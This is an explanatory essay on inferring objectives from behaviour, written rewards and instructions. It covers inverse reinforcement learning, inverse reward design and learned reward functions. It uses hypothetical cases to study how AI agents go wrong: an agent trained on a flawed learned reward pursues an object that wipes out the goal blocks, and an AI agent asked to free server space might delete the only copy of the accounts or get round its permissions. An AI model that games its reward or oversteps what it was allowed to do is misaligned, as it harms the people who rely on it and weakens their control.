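Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguities that matter from those that don't. Rewards that differ only in scale, like R and 5R, create the same incentives. So do rewards that differ by a constant at every step, provided that the process never ends. Other ambiguities remain only because the experimenter hasn't seen enough of the agent's behavior. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes a shortest path to a square called x. It may care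 only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y when doing so adds no steps. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then y must also give it a reward.

The same method can measure the smaller reward in the corridor. Suppose the agent gets one point for each step it finishes at the left end, r points for each step it finishes at the right end, and nothing elsewhere. Over ten steps, going left earns 9 points and going right earns 9r. If the experimenter moves the left end k cells further away, going left earns only 9 − k. If the agent still goes left when k is 3 but goes right when k is 4, then 9r is between 5 and 6, so r is between 0.56 and 0.67. This experiment changes the rules and keeps the objective fixed, which is the reverse of what paired environments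 do.

Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can choose any dynamics. She first runs a knockout tournament to find the agent's favourite state. She pairs the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair, so its choice shows which it prefers. All the pairs fit into one environment, and each new environment halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the state the agent likes least. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, its present state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the best state, seven more to find the worst, and another seven to estimate the value of every other state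 to within 0.01.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who can only add or remove walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square is worth 10 points, five squares are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by an average of more than 5 points on the square it misjudged most. To reduce this error, they choose each new maze to maximize the number of candidate reward functions it is guaranteed to exclude, whatever the agent does in it.

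Someone who only wants to copy the agent in the same maze can use any reward function that fits its behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier work had this aim and did not try to generalise to new tasks. The right reward function matters when a robot has to act somewhere else, or when someone wants to predict what the agent will do after the rules change.

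Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can be enough to fix an agent's objective if its choices are slightly random. Their agent gets a bonus for varying its actions, so it takes better actions more often but never takes one every time. An observer can use these frequencies to work out how much better one action is than another. If the bonus has a weight of 1 and the agent in cell 3 goes left nine times as often as right, then going left is better by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. But the observer can't tell whether those points come from the move itself or from what the agent expects to reach later.

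Cao and colleagues make this ambiguity exact. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and λ for the weight of the bonus. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward function

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum is over all next states s′, produces exactly the behaviour that the observer saw. Under this reward function, v(s) is how much each state is worth to the agent. The corridor's reward function consists of ten numbers, one for each of two actions in five cells. The agent's behaviour supplies only five independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so five remain free.

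A second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor can remove this freedom. Suppose its discount factor is 0, so it cares only about its next reward. If it also goes left nine times as often as right, the reward for the move itself accounts for all 2.2 points. If it goes each way equally often, the first agent must have favored left because of later rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that the behavior of two such agents, or of one agent under two sets of dynamics, determines the reward function up to an added constant, provided the two situations differ enough. The observer must also know λ and be right that the agent chooses in this way.

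Changing the rules can also show whether a system has an objective at all. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice sends the mouse the wrong way a quarter of the time, so a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenter changes the ice to send the mouse the wrong way three quarters of the time, choosing left gives the 70% chance. A mouse that wants cheese will switch once it has learned about the ice, but one with a fixed habit of choosing right won't.

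Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a trained policy that has stopped learning is usually not an agent, although the training process that produced it is. An experimenter who changes the rules only after training may therefore learn about the policy's learned behavior, but would have to retrain it to find the training process's objective.

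### Separating what people want from how well they pursue it

These methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or that its mistakes follow a known pattern. Without that assumption, they can't tell R from −R, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and changing the rules can't solve it. In every longer corridor and every maze, a good planner who wants to be at the left end of the corridor makes the same choices as someone with the opposite preferences who always picks whatever serves them worst.

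Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a believable account of a real person is probably much longer than many absurd ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods. A believable account has to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account in which the person wants to do whatever they do can leave out both. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture and support it with examples, because nobody has a formal definition of a believable account.

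Physicists can get by with correct predictions, but a robot that is supposed to help someone needs to know the person's reward function separately from their mistakes, because it would do opposite things for a person with the reward function R and a person with −R. This difference answers the objection that the argument would also rule out progress in physics, where someone could change both the laws and the starting conditions of a theory and keep the predictions the same.

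Designers don't have to rely on simplicity alone to infer an objective. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For example, most people assume that someone who runs for a train and misses it wanted to catch it. A designer can build such assumptions into a robot, but not all of them are universal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour.

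Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much such assumptions help. They simulated people with various biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in small environments with 64 possible reward functions. They calculated how much probability a robot would give to the true reward function after watching them. When the robot had the right model of a person's bias, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In one of their examples, a driver must merge behind slower traffic. A far-sighted driver stays in lane whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference.

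In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a robot that treated a biased person as rational apart from random errors sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. A robot that assumed the right type of bias, but only roughly the right strength, still did better than one that assumed rationality. This supports the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, since an approximate model of human error may be enough. But Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they could not check the inferred reward functions of real ones. To find out a real person's reward function, they would already have needed to know which biases affected what the person did and said.

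A person's beliefs create a further ambiguity. In the corridor, someone who goes right may want to be at the right end, or may want the charger and wrongly believe it is there. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible input but doesn't know what environment the system believes it is in. They show that the observer can always interpret the system as pursuing some goal given some beliefs, although the interpretation may be trivial. There are usually many such interpretations. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming the agent knows the rules, an assumption that is safer for a short corridor than for an office or a city.

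### Reading preferences from the state of a room

People also leave evidence of what they want in the places where they live and work. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an imagined case in which Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Because the vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room for some time, the robot can infer that she has been taking care not to break it.

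This is an application of Bayes' theorem, like inferring a game's goal from its layout. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to Alice caring about the vase. The vase would have a 98% chance of surviving her walks if she cares about it, but only a 20% chance if she doesn't. Finding it intact therefore raises the probability that she cares to 83%. The carpet in the room would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on it, so it provides little evidence about her.

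To make this inference, the robot has to know that vases break when people walk into them and that broken vases don't repair themselves. Otherwise, it couldn't infer anything from an intact vase. But these rules would be the same in a room full of broken vases, so the evidence has to come from the room's actual state.

Shah and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones: following the stated reward exactly, adding a penalty for any change to the room, and adding a penalty for making other states harder to reach.

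| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train on a track | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train that needs batteries, not mentioned in the task | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
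| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the second test, the robot that avoids change steps on the moving train and breaks it, because a broken train stays in one place. In the third, the robot finds two apples in a basket that used to be empty, infers that Alice wants apples in the basket and picks more. In the fourth, the robot sees that one of two batteries is gone and that the train is running. Since either motive would explain this, it infers both that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries, though the second conclusion is implausible and does no harm here.

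The last test shows the main weakness of the method. The vase is nowhere near Alice's route, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. Finding it intact therefore leaves the robot's odds even. In the experiment, the robot gave the vase almost no weight and walked into it. This happened only because the robot knew where Alice had started. If it had considered every possible starting point, some of her routes would have passed the vase, and finding it intact would have suggested that she cared about it.

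The state of a room can't easily replace an instruction. The reward function that best explains how someone left a room usually ranks the room's current state highest, so a robot that maximised it would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred reward to a stated one, with a weight that they adjust. They also give the method the environment's dynamics and a list of features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. They call these assumptions unrealistic and hope that later work can relax them.

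### Treating a written reward as evidence

Even when a designer writes a reward function, an AI system may still have to infer the objective, because people write reward functions with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer whose robot has to reach a target over grass and dirt. She rewards it for getting there quickly and for keeping off the grass. When the robot later comes to lava, which she never considered, it drives in.

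Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, and not as the definition of it. They assume that the probability of her writing a particular reward function is proportional to

exp(β × the true reward she would expect from the resulting behaviour in the training environment).

β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. At β = 0 she is equally likely to write any reward function, and at high values she nearly always writes one that works well in training. The robot uses Bayes' theorem to infer what she probably wants from what she wrote.

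There was no lava in training, so the engineer could have written the same reward function whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it, and the function is no evidence either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand language. Listeners usually take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Likewise, leaving lava out of the reward function would suggest that the engineer doesn't mind it only if she had seen lava in training.

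However, uncertainty about the lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose a shortcut across the lava saves 4 points, and the robot thinks the lava itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. Those values average zero, so the shortcut's expected value is 4 points, and a robot that maximises expected reward will take it. A robot that judges each route by its worst plausible result gives the shortcut −6 and goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine their method with cautious planning for this reason. Caution is an additional assumption, and its drawback is that the same robot would also go round a harmless patch of snow.

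A designer can reduce the uncertainty by writing rewards for more situations. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several training environments, so she doesn't have to find one that works in all of them. The robot treats each function as independent evidence of the same true reward. Like watching one agent in several mazes, this helps because the reward for one environment may settle what the others leave uncertain.

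### When a learned reward is right for the wrong reason

Developers who can't write a reward function often train a program to compute rewards instead. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined such programs in a simple grid where an agent gets one point for reaching a goal block that appears in one of two corners. They trained a program on examples labelled with the true reward, which is much better data than most developers have.

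The program's outputs closely matched the true reward, but it had learned a different rule. The agent covers the goal block when it reaches it, so the block disappears from the picture. The program gave about 0 if it detected a goal block anywhere and about 1 if it didn't. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with handmade pictures. When they removed the block, the program gave nearly 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When they put a block in both corners and moved the agent onto one, leaving the other visible, the program gave about 0.

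In a grid with two goal blocks, agents trained on this program did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The program gave about zero for reaching either block and slightly less than zero everywhere else, so reaching a block was still the best thing to do. To find a serious failure, Michaud and colleagues had to imagine adding an object to the grid that removed all the goal blocks. An agent trained on the program's output would head for that object and never earn a true point.

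The same happened in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. Removing the display made the learned reward much noisier, but an agent trained on this noisier reward did roughly as well as before. An error in a learned reward therefore matters only when it changes which behaviour earns the most reward. A developer can't find such errors by comparing the learned reward with the true one on the training data, because the two agree there. A difference elsewhere may be harmless, so she has to look for situations in which the two rewards would lead an agent to act differently.

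### Instructions in words

People now often give AI agents their objectives in words. An instruction can identify one goal among many in a few seconds, a great advantage over inferring the goal from behaviour. But most of what a person wants doesn't appear in the instruction. Someone who asks a robot for coffee doesn't add that it should leave the vase, the cat and the bank account as they are. Shah and colleagues relate this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI that arises because a full description of an action has to include everything that stays the same as well as what changes.

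The number of possible omissions doubles with each object, so in a room with ten objects there are 1,024 combinations that a person might care about. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) combines words with behaviour to narrow them down. When a person with the same instruction behaves differently in two scenes, the method prompts a language model for preferences that would explain the difference. For example, if someone carries a cup around a laptop but straight over a magazine, they probably care about keeping the laptop dry. The language model supplies general knowledge of what people tend to care about, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

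A manager looking at a folder of temporary files might tell an AI agent to free up space on the company's server. The agent finds that the largest file is the only copy of last year's accounts. Deleting it would follow the instruction literally, and nobody has forbidden it. But the manager had the temporary files in mind when she gave the instruction, so her silence about the accounts is no more a sign of permission than the engineer's silence about lava. Her silence would be stronger evidence of permission if she had listed the files to keep and left out the accounts.

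The agent could also ask. If it is 90% sure it has understood, the expected loss from going ahead is a tenth of the damage a misunderstanding would do. Asking is worthwhile if the answer would settle the matter and the time it takes is worth less than that expected loss. If a question takes one minute of the manager's time, the agent should ask when a mistake would waste more than ten minutes of it. Moving a temporary file to the wrong folder would waste less than that, and deleting the accounts would waste far more. Asking can't replace every assumption, though, because the agent has to know roughly how much a mistake would matter to decide whether to ask.

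The manager can also limit what the agent is able to do. The instruction "Don't delete the accounts" is part of the agent's objective, and it works only if the agent understands it and gives it enough weight. Removing the agent's permission to delete files outside one folder changes the rules instead, and it works whatever the agent wants, as long as the agent has no other way to delete them. That can be guaranteed in a world like logical chess, where the list of possible moves is complete, but it is hard to guarantee on a real server, where the agent may be able to delete the files by running a program or changing a setting. Permissions also don't specify which files inside the folder the agent should delete. A careful manager therefore needs both instructions and permissions, with the strictest permissions on anything that nobody could restore.

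### Writing and testing an objective

Developers should write the objective separately from the simulator, as the Game Description Language does with its goal clauses. They can then run the same environment with a different objective and see whether an agent's behaviour changes. They can also check that the environment doesn't reveal the objective by accident. Michaud and colleagues, for example, recommend removing the score display from Atari games when testing methods that learn rewards.

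It also helps to record which situations the designer considered. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether she left lava out of the objective because it doesn't matter or because she never thought of it. If the objective rewards useful steps as well as the final result, she should note which rewards are which, because an agent may otherwise pursue the steps without achieving the result.

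The most important tests are those in which rival objectives require different actions. If a developer wants a robot to go to its charger, but the charger is at the left end of the corridor in every test, a robot that has only learned to go left will pass them all, much as the CoinRun agent succeeded in training. Even a thousand successes would not change the relative odds of the two objectives.

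Now the developer moves the charger to the right end. If a robot that seeks the charger would go right 95% of the time, and a robot that favours the left end would go right 5% of the time, then seeing it go right once changes even odds to 19 to 1 in favour of seeking the charger. The developer can choose such tests by listing the objectives that fit the training data and finding situations where their best policies differ. The list will never be complete, so she should start with the objectives that would do the most harm.
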